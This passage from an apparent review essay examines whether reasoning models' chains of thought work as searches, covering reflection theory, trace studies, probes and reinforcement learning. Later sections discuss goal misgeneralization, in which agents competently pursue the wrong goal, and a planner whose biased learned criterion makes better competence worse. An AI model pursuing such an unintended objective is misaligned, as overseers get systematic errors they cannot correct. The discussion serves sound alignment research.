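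Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. If reflection sometimes flags correct steps, the compute required rises roughly in proportion to the number of false flags per step. Late detection of mistakes increases it much more. If reflection can take up to $\Delta$ steps to detect a mistake, the term containing $\gamma$ grows by a factor of $1 + W + \dots + W^{\Delta}$. With two options per step, that factor is 15 for a delay of three steps and 2,047 for a delay of ten.

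Could training produce a model that uses flags like this? Wolf and colleagues show that a model could learn to by imitating transcripts of efficient searches, and that the number of transcripts required grows only polynomially. They also study a simplified version of RLVR in which training adds one attempt at a time to the chain. If flags are right with probability $p_r$, which has to be above one half, the best way to use them is to subtract

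$$\eta = \log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}$$

for each one. Flags that are right 75% of the time give $\eta = \ln 3$. This identifies the best policy for such a setting, which is some way from showing that reinforcement learning finds it, and Wolf and colleagues don't claim that it does.

### Late flags and misplaced confidence

In Proposition 4.1, reflection flags only mistakes in the second half of an attempt until it has eliminated all of them. If every wrong beginning can continue in at least two ways, the probability of a correct first step does not change for $2^{n/2}$ rounds, because a flag lowers the score of the flagged step but not of earlier steps. A wrong first step can lead to at least $2^{n/2}$ late steps, and each failure removes only one. In the 20-step problem, the model would still have a 50% chance of choosing the correct first step after 1,024 failures.

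Wolf and colleagues conclude that late reflection has no asymptotic advantage over independent sampling. That seems a little too strong. Suppose each flag in the 20-step problem catches the first mistake after step 10. The model still has to get the first ten steps right by luck, which happens once in 1,024 attempts, but it has to do so at most 11 times. This takes no more than about 11,000 attempts on average, compared with a million for independent sampling. The number of attempts still grows exponentially with the length of the problem, so late flags can't make a really long one feasible.

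Proposition 4.2 covers approval, where the model raises the scores of steps it marks as good. If it approves a wrong step, every other option at that point loses probability, including the right one, so the chance of solving the problem falls. With two equally likely options and $\eta = \ln 3$, approving the wrong one cuts the probability of the right one from 1/2 to 1/4. Wolf and colleagues think rejection is the safer kind of feedback, because a model can't confirm that a step is correct until it has solved the problem.

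### If the first step is a reading of the question

The following is an inference from the two propositions, neither of which mentions interpretation, and not a claim by Wolf and colleagues. The first step in a chain of thought is often to decide what the question means. A misreading at that step is the earliest possible mistake, and every later step depends on it. It may also be the hardest mistake to flag, as with the model that takes "exactly once" to mean "at most once".

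Suppose a model misreads a question 30% of the time. Under either reading, it reaches the answer that fits that reading 40% of the time and otherwise makes a random slip. It is right 28% of the time, gives the misreading's answer 12% of the time, and gives various other wrong answers the remaining 60%. If the model then reflects in a way that catches every slip but never rechecks its reading, it is right 70% of the time and gives the misreading's answer 30% of the time. Accuracy more than doubles, but the misreading's answer now accounts for every error, up from one in six.

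Approval could make this worse. Suppose the model misreads a question and then writes that the question "clearly" has that meaning. If this works like a positive flag with $\eta = \ln 3$, the probability of the misreading rises from 30% to 56%.

A misreading can also be worse than the late flags of Proposition 4.1, because a misread question may have a clean answer, which leaves the model nothing to flag, so it stops. With a late flag, the model at least detects that it has failed and keeps trying. But some misreadings lead to absurd results, such as a negative number of passengers, and a model might trace the absurdity back to the reading. The inference holds only if models rarely do that, which experiments on misread questions could test.

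### Tests on real models

Wolf and colleagues first simulated their rules on random trees with three options per step. The number of attempts stayed manageable as the trees got deeper only when flags came early. Because the simulation had their assumptions built in, it tests only the mathematics.

They then tested whether a language model can find the first mistake in a solution. They wrote out chains of arithmetic and solutions to linear equations, put one wrong calculation into each, and worked the remaining steps correctly from the wrong result. Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, a small model, identified the exact step where the mistake occurred in a substantial share of cases, and most of its wrong answers pointed to a later step.

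This supports the second assumption only in part. The mistakes in the test are false statements, and redoing a single line is enough to detect one. In the theorem, a step is wrong if no solution can follow from it, even though the step may contain no false statement. In the 24 puzzle, 6 − 4 = 2 is correct arithmetic, but the numbers it leaves can't make 24. To flag that step, a model has to know that every continuation fails. On harder problems, this can take as much work as the search itself.

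The other main test used AIME 2025, a set of competition problems for American high-school students, and two small reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Wolf and colleagues cut each chain of thought about every 1,000 tokens and made the model answer immediately from each cut 100 times to estimate its chance of success. This chance tended to rise towards 1, with some setbacks, in chains that ended correctly, but it stayed low and fluctuated in chains that ended wrongly.

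The rising chance of success in successful chains is weak evidence of search. These chains were selected because they ended in the right answer, so the chance had to be high by the end, and a straightforward derivation that never considered alternatives would show the same pattern. The changes in the chance of success between one self-correction and the next are more informative. Most were small, some were negative, and a few were large increases. In a related test, the researchers repeatedly prompted the model to reconsider its answer and answer again. A few rounds sometimes raised the chance of success from below 5% to nearly 100%, though others had no effect or did harm. We would expect these results if reflection only occasionally finds the important mistake. But the reflection passages could also contain new reasoning, so the gains may not come from flagging mistakes.

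The fourth assumption, that a model never resumes from beyond a rejected step, fails often. Wolf and colleagues looked at failed chains on the same problems and counted how many repeatedly went back to something the model had already rejected:

| Size of model (parameters) | Always taking the most probable token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 83% | 48% |
| 7 billion | 52% | 38% |
| 14 billion | 44% | 28% |

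Larger models loop less, and all three models in the table are tiny by current standards, so the problem may be milder in the best systems, though the table doesn't establish this.

Another difficulty is that the formula counts flags on a particular step, but a model can phrase one idea in dozens of ways. If it rejects "reduce both sides modulo 2" and then tries "check whether both sides are even", the first rejection doesn't help unless the model treats the two as the same step. Defining steps by their meaning instead of their wording assumes that it does. If each phrasing counted separately, $W$ would be enormous, and the bound grows in proportion to $W$.

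The chance of a good next step may also shrink as a problem goes on. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, measured this with a benchmark of unfamiliar logic problems. In small models the chance fell faster than linearly with depth, while in frontier models it held up somewhat better. The theorem allows for a small $\gamma$, because only its logarithm enters the bound, but flagging cannot produce a step that the model would never propose.

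Counting attempts also leaves out running time and text length. Independent samples can run at the same time, while attempts within one chain must run one after another and make the text longer. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that in-context search can be much more efficient than sampling from a base model, but that majority voting can overtake it when the token limit is high, using more compute in total.

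The theory implies that search helps most on deep problems, and models trained to backtrack provide some evidence for this. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared them with models trained to give solutions directly. The backtracking models did better on Sudoku, where a solver may have to make many dependent choices, but worse on CountDown, a relative of the 24 puzzle in which the player combines four numbers in only three steps to reach a target. When the researchers made CountDown deeper by stacking several games together, the gap narrowed sharply and in some cases reversed.

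## What reasoning traces show about search in practice

A chain of thought is easiest to check for search when the problem is a puzzle with known positions and legal moves. A program can then read the chain and list the positions the model reached, skipped and revisited.

In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) took this approach with eight tasks, including the 24 puzzle. They required models to write each step in a fixed notation. By their strict standard, an exploration is systematic if every move is legal, it reaches at least one solution, and it contains no superfluous steps. A step is superfluous if removing it would not break the chain or lose a solution or a dead end.

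The models fell short of this standard in eight ways. They made illegal moves, such as using a number twice in the 24 puzzle. They skipped parts of the problem, or went back to a garbled version of an earlier position. They revisited positions they had already explored, and some got stuck in loops. They also worked from outdated positions, miscalculated, and gave final answers that contradicted their own work. Asked to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before it found 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Another went back and forth between two failed ideas 90 times, until it ran out of tokens.

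A toy model shows why skipping matters. Suppose a puzzle is a tree of $d$ two-way choices with $m$ solutions at its tips. A systematic search always finds one. A wanderer sometimes overlooks a branch, and $q$ is the probability that it keeps the branch it needs at a given level. Its chance of success is

$$p = 1-\left(1-q^{\,d-1}\right)^m.$$

With $q = 0.9$ and ten solutions, the wanderer succeeds 99% of the time at a depth of 10 but only 38% of the time at a depth of 30, so a benchmark of shallow puzzles with many solutions would hide the weakness. However, the formula treats the solutions as independent, even though overlooking a branch would lose every solution on it. The formula also assumes the omissions rather than measuring them.

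Lu and colleagues asked six models to write out every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items (the list 1, 1, 2 has three). The models found a smaller share of the orderings as the total number grew. This share fell fastest in the smaller models, but it also fell in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, which were among the strongest models of early 2025.

This is good evidence of poor bookkeeping, but weaker evidence against search. Every ordering is a valid answer, so the model never has to reject a candidate, and a long list is hard to write out even if the model can work out each next item. The standard is also so strict that a person who solves the 24 puzzle after trying 6 × 4 twice would fail it.

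### Learning from recorded searches

Stream of Search, a 2024 project by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, trained a language model on written records of searches, including the dead ends. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* used the same idea to test when one long search beats many short attempts. It trained tiny networks from scratch, with 17 million parameters for CountDown and 38 million for Sudoku. Some networks learned from complete records of a depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying another. Others saw only the correct paths from those searches. At test time, the networks trained on complete searches wrote one long chain, while the others made many independent attempts using the same total computation.

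The long search did better on Sudoku but worse on CountDown, partly because of depth and partly because of the quality of the recorded searches. The search program solved 98% of the Sudoku boards but only 57% of the CountDown games, and the CountDown network reproduced the program's inefficiencies. It tended to make many mistakes on the same games as the program. The network trained only on correct paths usually needed fewer than ten attempts.

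Writing out every step also hurt performance. The network solved 102 of 200 test games when it wrote out every step of each search, and 124 when one step was left unwritten. It had apparently learned to do that step internally.

A perfect checker picked out any correct answer among the independent attempts, but a chatbot often has no such checker. When a majority vote replaced the checker, accuracy on CountDown was about the same as for a single attempt. Many games have several correct solutions, which split the vote. So the result for CountDown applies to tasks where answers are easy to check.

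### Answers that settle before the chain ends

A chain can contain many attempts that don't affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) tested for this by cutting chains after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. They used three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions, and kept only the chains where reasoning had improved the model's answer.

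The answer usually settled abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the most influential sentence typically raised the model's confidence 4.6 times as much as the next most influential one. The answer settled 43% to 68% of the way through that model's chains, depending on the task, but only 13% to 23% of the way through those of Google's Gemma 4. Much of the text after that point consisted of doubts and rechecks that did not change the answer.

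The reasoning before the model settled on an answer looked more like search. In many chains, the model gave one confident answer when cut off early and a different one when cut off later. On competition-style mathematics problems, these chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Separate chains for the same problem also tended to pass through the same temporary answers, with a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets.

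Scalena and colleagues then changed 20% of the numbers in the text before the settling point, and gpt-oss-20b kept its original answer in 61% of cases. When they instead changed 20% of the numbers after that point, it kept its answer in 95%. The comparison is a little uneven, because in the second case the model could still read the intact earlier text. Even so, the model was clearly using what it had written before the settling point.

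The late rechecks may be more useful than they look. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, and this method places the settling point after any check that overturns the answer, so the checks counted as late are only those that didn't change it. Measuring how often late checks catch errors would require planting errors for them to find.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) counted the answers that three 32-billion-parameter models wrote in their chains of thought, on questions ranging from grade-school arithmetic to graduate science (*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*). In 84% to 89% of chains, the model proposed only one distinct answer, and it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average. The models often rechecked their answers but rarely changed them. However, the count misses any method that a model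 abandoned before reaching an answer, and some questions were so easy that there was little to revise.

### Decisions made before the reasoning

A model may make some choices before its chain of thought starts. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes could often predict whether it would call an external tool. When the researchers altered the activity to push the decision the other way, behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The model then often justified the new choice in its chain of thought.

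*Why2Speak* (2026) gives a counterexample.

*Why2Speak* examines a model that chooses between acting and abstaining. For the first three-quarters of the model's reasoning, a probe could barely predict the decision, scoring at most 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. By the end, its score had risen to 0.976. The final score may only reflect what the model had just written, but the low earlier scores suggest that the decision formed late.

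Probes can also mislead because a model's internal activity has to contain a candidate's name just before the model writes it, whether or not the model has chosen that candidate. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the next candidate a model would mention and for its final answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate, the next-candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time and the final-answer probe 22.1%, close to chance. With Qwen3-8B and a different task and probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. A successful probe therefore doesn't establish that the model has decided. The forced answers of Scalena and colleagues avoid this problem because they come from the model's output.

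Han and colleagues also found that writing out its reasoning helped Llama-3.1-8B on a synthetic task with several candidates. The model scored 17.8%, which is chance level, when it answered directly and 51.1% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

### Training on meaningless traces

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models from scratch on a formal solver's step-by-step records. Some models learned from correct records and others from records unrelated to the problems they were paired with. The two groups performed about equally well, and the models trained on unrelated records did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Even the models trained on correct records sometimes reached a correct solution through invalid steps. These results are evidence against the idea that the text of a chain carries out a search, since training on unrelated records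 should then have ruined performance.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, describes similar experiments with mazes. The models were trained to imitate records of A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and swapping the records between mazes before training did not reduce accuracy. Reinforcement learning then made the models trained on swapped records more accurate, but their traces remained almost entirely invalid. The group suggests that a consistent pattern in the traces may matter more than their meaning.

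On unfamiliar problems, models can also give a correct answer with an invalid trace. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines models trained only on valid solutions to synthetic grade-school problems. When the problems took 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace, compared with 31.6% when they took 23.

These experiments show that a trace that looks like A\* need not come from a model that is running A\*. They don't establish that the text of the chain has no effect on the answer in larger reasoning models, which learned ordinary language first and whose chains don't follow a solver's format. In gpt-oss-20b, changing a fifth of the early numbers in the chain changed the answer in 39% of cases, so the chain's content did affect the answer in that model.

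### Search without words

A model might also search without writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs its internal state through the same four layers for many rounds before it produces a word. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of rounds, so its output layers can turn the state into an answer after any round. This let Cui and Ye track the model's preferred answer over 30 rounds on 260 multiple-choice questions.

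When the model was asked what starfish are, it first spread its probability over all four options, then favoured "fish", and finally settled on "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a backtrack when the model favoured one option for at least three rounds, later favoured another for at least three, and ended with the second. The model backtracked in 32% of instances. The abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question in 72% of backtracks, and the new option was correct in 52%. Exploration lasted 54% more rounds when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

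Cui and Ye compare the 72% with a chance level of 25%. But their figures imply that the abandoned option was always one of the three wrong answers, so a third is the fairer comparison, and 72% is still well above that. Instances with a backtrack were also 34% more accurate than the others, but this is only a correlation, and the questions that prompt backtracking may differ from the rest.

It is less certain that this is search. The questions included the candidates, so the model didn't have to come up with any. The model's favourite can also change without the model rejecting the earlier one. If word associations take effect in early rounds and factual knowledge in later ones, the model will lean towards "fish" first without ever testing it. The result also comes from one small model with an unusual design, so it is weak evidence about how ordinary reasoning models work.

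### A confidence signal that controls backtracking

The best evidence of evaluation inside ordinary reasoning models comes from Cheng and colleagues. They had a model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each answer it proposed in its chain. They then took the difference between the network's average internal activity in high-confidence and low-confidence cases, which gave them a pattern they could add to the activity or subtract from it.

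Adding the pattern just after a proposed answer lowered the probability that the next word would be something like "Wait" or "But" by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised that probability by 36 to 42 points. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding the pattern from an answer in the middle of a chain onward, the rest of the chain was about 1,300 tokens shorter on average and contained about four fewer proposed answers. Subtracting it made the rest about 2,500 tokens longer. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

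This comes close to testing whether a verdict changes the next step, and it is better evidence than the words in the chain. When the researchers rewrote a proposed answer to sound confident, the probability of backtracking hardly changed in two models and fell slightly in the third. (Adding an extra confident sentence did make all three likelier to stop.)

An evaluation also has to favour better candidates, and the evidence for this is weaker. In the two models trained with RLVR, the signal was higher when the model was about to stop, even in chains that ended with a wrong answer. So a model can stop because its confidence is high even when its answer is wrong. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which probes found information about whether an answer was correct, and reports that this information was closely related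 to reflection. That suggests the models' internal evaluations are better than random.

Cheng and colleagues caution that a signal can control backtracking when researchers manipulate it, even if the model doesn't normally rely on it. In the third model, which was trained to imitate R1's outputs, the signal didn't correlate with stopping at all.

Adding confidence makes the model accept candidates more readily, but it doesn't replace the model's objective the way changing the target from 24 to 26 would. The pattern was nearly the same for all five sets of questions, so the signal probably represents confidence in general rather than the requirements of a particular task.

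### What reinforcement learning adds

RLVR might create the ability to backtrack, or the base model might already have it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions using pass@$k$, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its expected pass@$k$ on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$.

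The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the chains for the hardest grade-school problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one valid chain for 24 out of 25.

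Training can raise accuracy while narrowing coverage. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@128 is about 92%. If training raises one problem to 80% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 40% and pass@128 drops to 50%. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes good chains more likely but doesn't produce new kinds of reasoning, while imitating a stronger model can.

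Later work disputes the second part. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during ordinary RLVR training, but it also lost the ability to solve a growing number of problems it could solve before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the usual limit to the lack of any training signal on problems where every attempt fails, and proposes ordering the training problems to get around it.

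The two sides may partly be describing the same thing at different scales. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves simple steps and so builds reasoning paths that the base model lacked. In the 20-step problem with two options per step, raising the chance of a correct step from 50% to 95% would raise the success rate of a single attempt from about one in a million to 36%. Training would have made a practically unsolvable problem solvable just by reweighting steps that the model could already take.

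Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied which steps reinforcement learning changes. It had raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

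Making the base model start with "Alright" was enough to produce some of the gain, raising its score to 13.2%. But inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices, and neither did a sampling method that favours responses to which the base model already assigns high probability. The trained model seems to have learned what to do at particular points in a solution, which is more than a habit of writing "Wait".

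Studies of models' internals also suggest that reasoning training reuses what the base model already has. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a pattern taken from a base model's internal activity triggers backtracking in the reasoning model built on it, though it doesn't fully explain the behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes a model's outputs but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

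The CountDown networks show that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what a model can do beforehand. After reinforcement learning, the network trained on correct paths solved over 40% of the games at the first attempt, but it could already solve these games within 64 attempts, and it lost much of its variety, which is the pattern Yue and colleagues describe. Reinforcement learning improved the search itself in the network trained on recorded searches. That network went on to solve nearly 70% of the games, compared with 57% for the program it had imitated, and its pattern of mistakes became less like the program's.

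Whether a model searches in practice depends more on how often it backtracks than on whether the base model could occasionally do so. A model that backtracks in one chain out of a hundred rarely searches when answering a user, so training it to backtrack whenever it is stuck changes how it works.

### Which of the five properties appear

The evidence differs a good deal between the five properties:

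| Property | Shown in | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Serial steps | Llama-3.1-8B on a synthetic task; gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics | Training on meaningless traces can also help |
| Several candidates | Models up to o3 on puzzles; gpt-oss-20b on mathematics | Models skip and repeat candidates, and usually propose only one final answer |
| Evaluation | Three 32-billion-parameter models, as a confidence signal | High confidence can accompany wrong answers |
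| Revision | Small networks on Sudoku and CountDown; gpt-oss-20b before its answer settles | Rare once a model has proposed an answer |
| Swappable objective | No model in these studies | Confidence affects when a model stops, not what it looks for |

In-context search therefore fairly describes some chains, mainly those on problems hard enough to make the model change course. On easier questions, much of a long chain repeats an answer the model already has. Most of the evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, because many of these tests require access to a model's internals. Larger models may search more reliably.

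## How each kind of computation should fail on unfamiliar inputs

If some chains of thought work as searches, they should change which mistakes a model makes on unfamiliar inputs. An error of execution is a slip in carrying out the task, such as a wrong sum. In an error of interpretation, the model takes the question to be asking something else. In an error of objective, it accepts or rejects candidates by the wrong criterion, even if it has read the question correctly. The prediction rests on four premises:

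1. A learned mapping becomes less reliable where its training data end.
2. A search can recover from poor first guesses by checking them.
3. A search can't correct the criterion it checks against.
4. Slips differ from one run to the next, while misreadings and wrong objectives recur.

On unfamiliar inputs, searching should therefore remove errors of execution but leave, or even strengthen, errors of interpretation and objective. A reasoning model would then make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them would be systematic.

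### Where the training data end

Training fits a network to its examples and only indirectly determines what it does far from them. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* argues that an amortized optimizer's abilities on new inputs depend entirely on how well its learned function generalizes. Millidge, who wrote it, expects the optimizer's behaviour on those inputs to stay close to its past behaviour. He gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves how to align AI with human intentions. The training data contain no such book, so a model that has learned the data well will write something like today's speculation.

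A direct optimizer has no such anchor, so according to Millidge its behaviour can, with enough computation, diverge arbitrarily from anything it did before. If you reverse a chess engine's objective so that it tries to lose, it will start giving its pieces away, even if it has never done so before. Millidge concludes that a direct optimizer's safety depends on its reward function, while an amortized optimizer's safety also depends on its training data.

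Commenters on the post doubted that amortized optimizers are so predictable. One pointed out that nobody can list all the unfamiliar inputs a model might receive, so measurements on familiar ones may not show how badly it will fail. Another noted that if training explores widely enough, extreme solutions will enter the data and the amortized model will learn them too.

Another difference is that Millidge compares a system with its own past, while the prediction is about how one run compares with another. A direct optimizer could do the same unprecedented thing in every run, and a learned mapping could stay close to its training but still give a different wrong answer each time.

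In a reasoning model, the learned policy generates the candidates, so they still depend on the model's training, but a long search gives rare candidates more chances to appear. A step that the policy takes on average once in a thousand attempts will appear at least once in 63% of searches with a thousand attempts. If the criterion favours that step, the search will return it, even though the model would almost never have taken it when answering directly.

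### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The best objection to this contrast is that learned mappings can fail just as consistently as searches. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

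Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer does anything sensible. To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta'(d).$$

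The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing a reward $R$, averaged over possible rewards. The second is its probability if the agent is following a fixed rule $d$ with no goal, averaged over possible rules. The weights $\eta$ and $\eta'$ express how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward but the first probability is higher than the second. In a small grid world, this test put the probability that an agent was goal-directed at 0.9999 when it walked to the goal's old position and at 0.07 when it got stuck.

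Other games produced the same pattern. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent was trained in levels where keys were scarce and was rewarded only for opening chests. When keys were plentiful, it made detours to collect them all, although half were useless.

None of these agents was shown to search. They were feedforward networks, which map each image of the game to an action, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, likewise define the failure by behaviour and say that it can happen without explicit search. In one of their examples, DeepMind's language model Gopher learned a task from its prompt alone. The prompt contained ten dialogues about evaluating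 expressions such as x + y − 3, each including the model's questions to the user about the values of two unknowns. When the researchers then gave it 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" before answering 8.

So a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal need not be searching. The models that kept counting face cards by the old rule need not have been searching either. The most we can predict is that the same model's errors will become more systematic when it searches more.

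The wrong goal seems to come from training. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that the training objective matters too. In its formal model, goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes the average score, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst-case regret (regret is how far the agent's score falls short of the best achievable score). In grid worlds, regret-based training methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy the theory describes.

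### When the checker is learned too

Checking an answer to the 24 puzzle is much easier than finding one. But a reasoning model learned how to guess and how to check during training, and both may fail on an unfamiliar problem.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025) studied this in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, using 7-billion-parameter models and separate verifiers, networks trained to score partial solutions. As in Tree of Thoughts, the search kept only the highest-scoring continuations at each step. It beat plain sampling when it produced one complete solution per problem but did worse than plain sampling when it produced 32. In 77% to 89% of the failures with one type of verifier, the search had generated a promising partial solution that the verifier ranked too low to keep.

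The search fell further behind sampling on unfamiliar problems. With a verifier that estimates whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, the search trailed sampling by 24 percentage points at 32 solutions on the hardest level of a set of competition problems. The gap grew to 33 points when the models had trained only on easier levels. With a verifier that judges whether each step is correct, training only on easier levels widened the gap by only about one point.

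These figures make search look somewhat worse than it would be in ordinary use. Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions was right, which rewards variety. A user usually gets one answer, and with one solution per problem, search was still ahead on the unfamiliar level, but by only 1 to 5 points.

A flawed check can either spread a model's errors over many wrong answers or concentrate them on one. Suppose a model proposes the right answer 20% of the time and each of eight wrong answers 10% of the time, and keeps proposing answers until its check accepts one. The check accepts the right answer 90% of the time and a wrong answer 12.5% of the time on average. The model is then right in 64% of runs. If the check is equally likely to accept each wrong answer, the errors spread evenly over all eight, and two wrong runs agree one time in eight. If the check instead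 always accepts one particular wrong answer and always rejects the other seven, the model is still right in 64% of runs, but all its errors are identical.

Search more than triples the model's accuracy in both cases, but only the fixed blind spot makes the errors systematic. The prediction therefore depends on checkers failing in a repeatable way, and a checker might fail erratically on unfamiliar inputs.

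### Can a search correct its own criterion?

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a planner with two learned parts. One part predicts what each action will lead to, and the other scores the predicted outcomes. Better predictions make the planner more competent. But if the scores are systematically biased, better predictions can also make it more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. This is one way search could worsen the effects of a wrong objective.

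Unlike that planner, a model using a chain of thought can reread the question, write down two possible readings and choose the one that fits better, so the readings themselves become candidates in its search. In the 24 puzzle, a model that takes "exactly once" to mean "at most once" might find during its search that 4 × 6 makes the puzzle suspiciously easy, and correct its interpretation.

To do this, however, the model needs another criterion, such as a sense of what puzzle setters usually intend. It could question that criterion too, but eventually it must apply some standard without checking it. The premise holds for that last standard, but we can't use it to predict which misreadings a model will catch. "Search cannot repair an interpretation" is therefore too strong as a general rule.

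Having the necessary information doesn't guarantee a correction either. In another example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new bot and did far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though it could observe its penalties. The agent wrote no chain of thought, so a reasoning model might do better with the same information.

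A system may also contain more than one criterion. The CoinRun agent was trained alongside a critic, a component that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of a level. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running to the right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Training on the same reward had given the two components different wrong goals. If a reasoning model's proposals and checks also follow different criteria, its errors may depend on which prevails in a given run.

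### The 24 puzzle with a misread rule

If the model doesn't catch this misreading, its search succeeds quickly. Given 1, 3, 4 and 6, it might return 4 × 6 or (1 + 3) × 6, depending on which it tries first, and its check will accept either.

If six of ten runs return 4 × 6 and four return (1 + 3) × 6, two runs chosen at random give the same answer 47% of the time. Judged by its answers, the model looks only moderately consistent, even though it misread the rule in the same way every time. A more varied search would split the runs more evenly between the two solutions and make the model look even less consistent.

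The correct solution, 6/(1 − 3/4), also satisfies the misread rule. A model could therefore misread the question and still answer correctly, and anyone who looked only at wrong answers would miss the misreading.

One has to judge consistency separately for answers, interpretations and objectives. These four invented runs show how they can come apart:

| Run | Rule as the model states it | What its check requires | Answer |
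|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each number at most once | Total of 24, no number repeated | 4 × 6 |
| B | Each number at most once | Total of 24, no number repeated | (1 + 3) × 6 |
| C | Each number exactly once | Total of 24 | 4 × 6 |
| D | Each number exactly once | Total of 24, every number used once | 6/(1 − 3/4) |

Runs A and B have the same interpretation and objective but different answers. Runs A and C have the same answer, but in C the model read the rule correctly and then failed to apply it when checking. One could tell A from C by asking the model, partway through, to judge 6 + 6 + 6 + 6. The check in A would reject it for repeating a number, while the check in C would accept it.

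Search could also make misreading the puzzle more common. A model that starts with the correct rule may fail many times because the only solution is hard to find. If it then switches to the looser rule, it can immediately find an answer that satisfies it. Reconsidering the rule, which should help, would lead the model away from the correct interpretation. One could test this conjecture by checking whether the rules a model states become looser after repeated failures.

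### If small deviations accumulate

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, expect errors to scatter as reasoning gets longer. They argue that variation usually builds up over a sequence of steps unless something corrects it, and that it takes considerable effort to make a system that evolves step by step behave like an optimizer. A comment on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* similarly argues that small mistakes in a planner's predictions or actions grow quickly without feedback, which is why practical control systems observe the result of each action and plan again.

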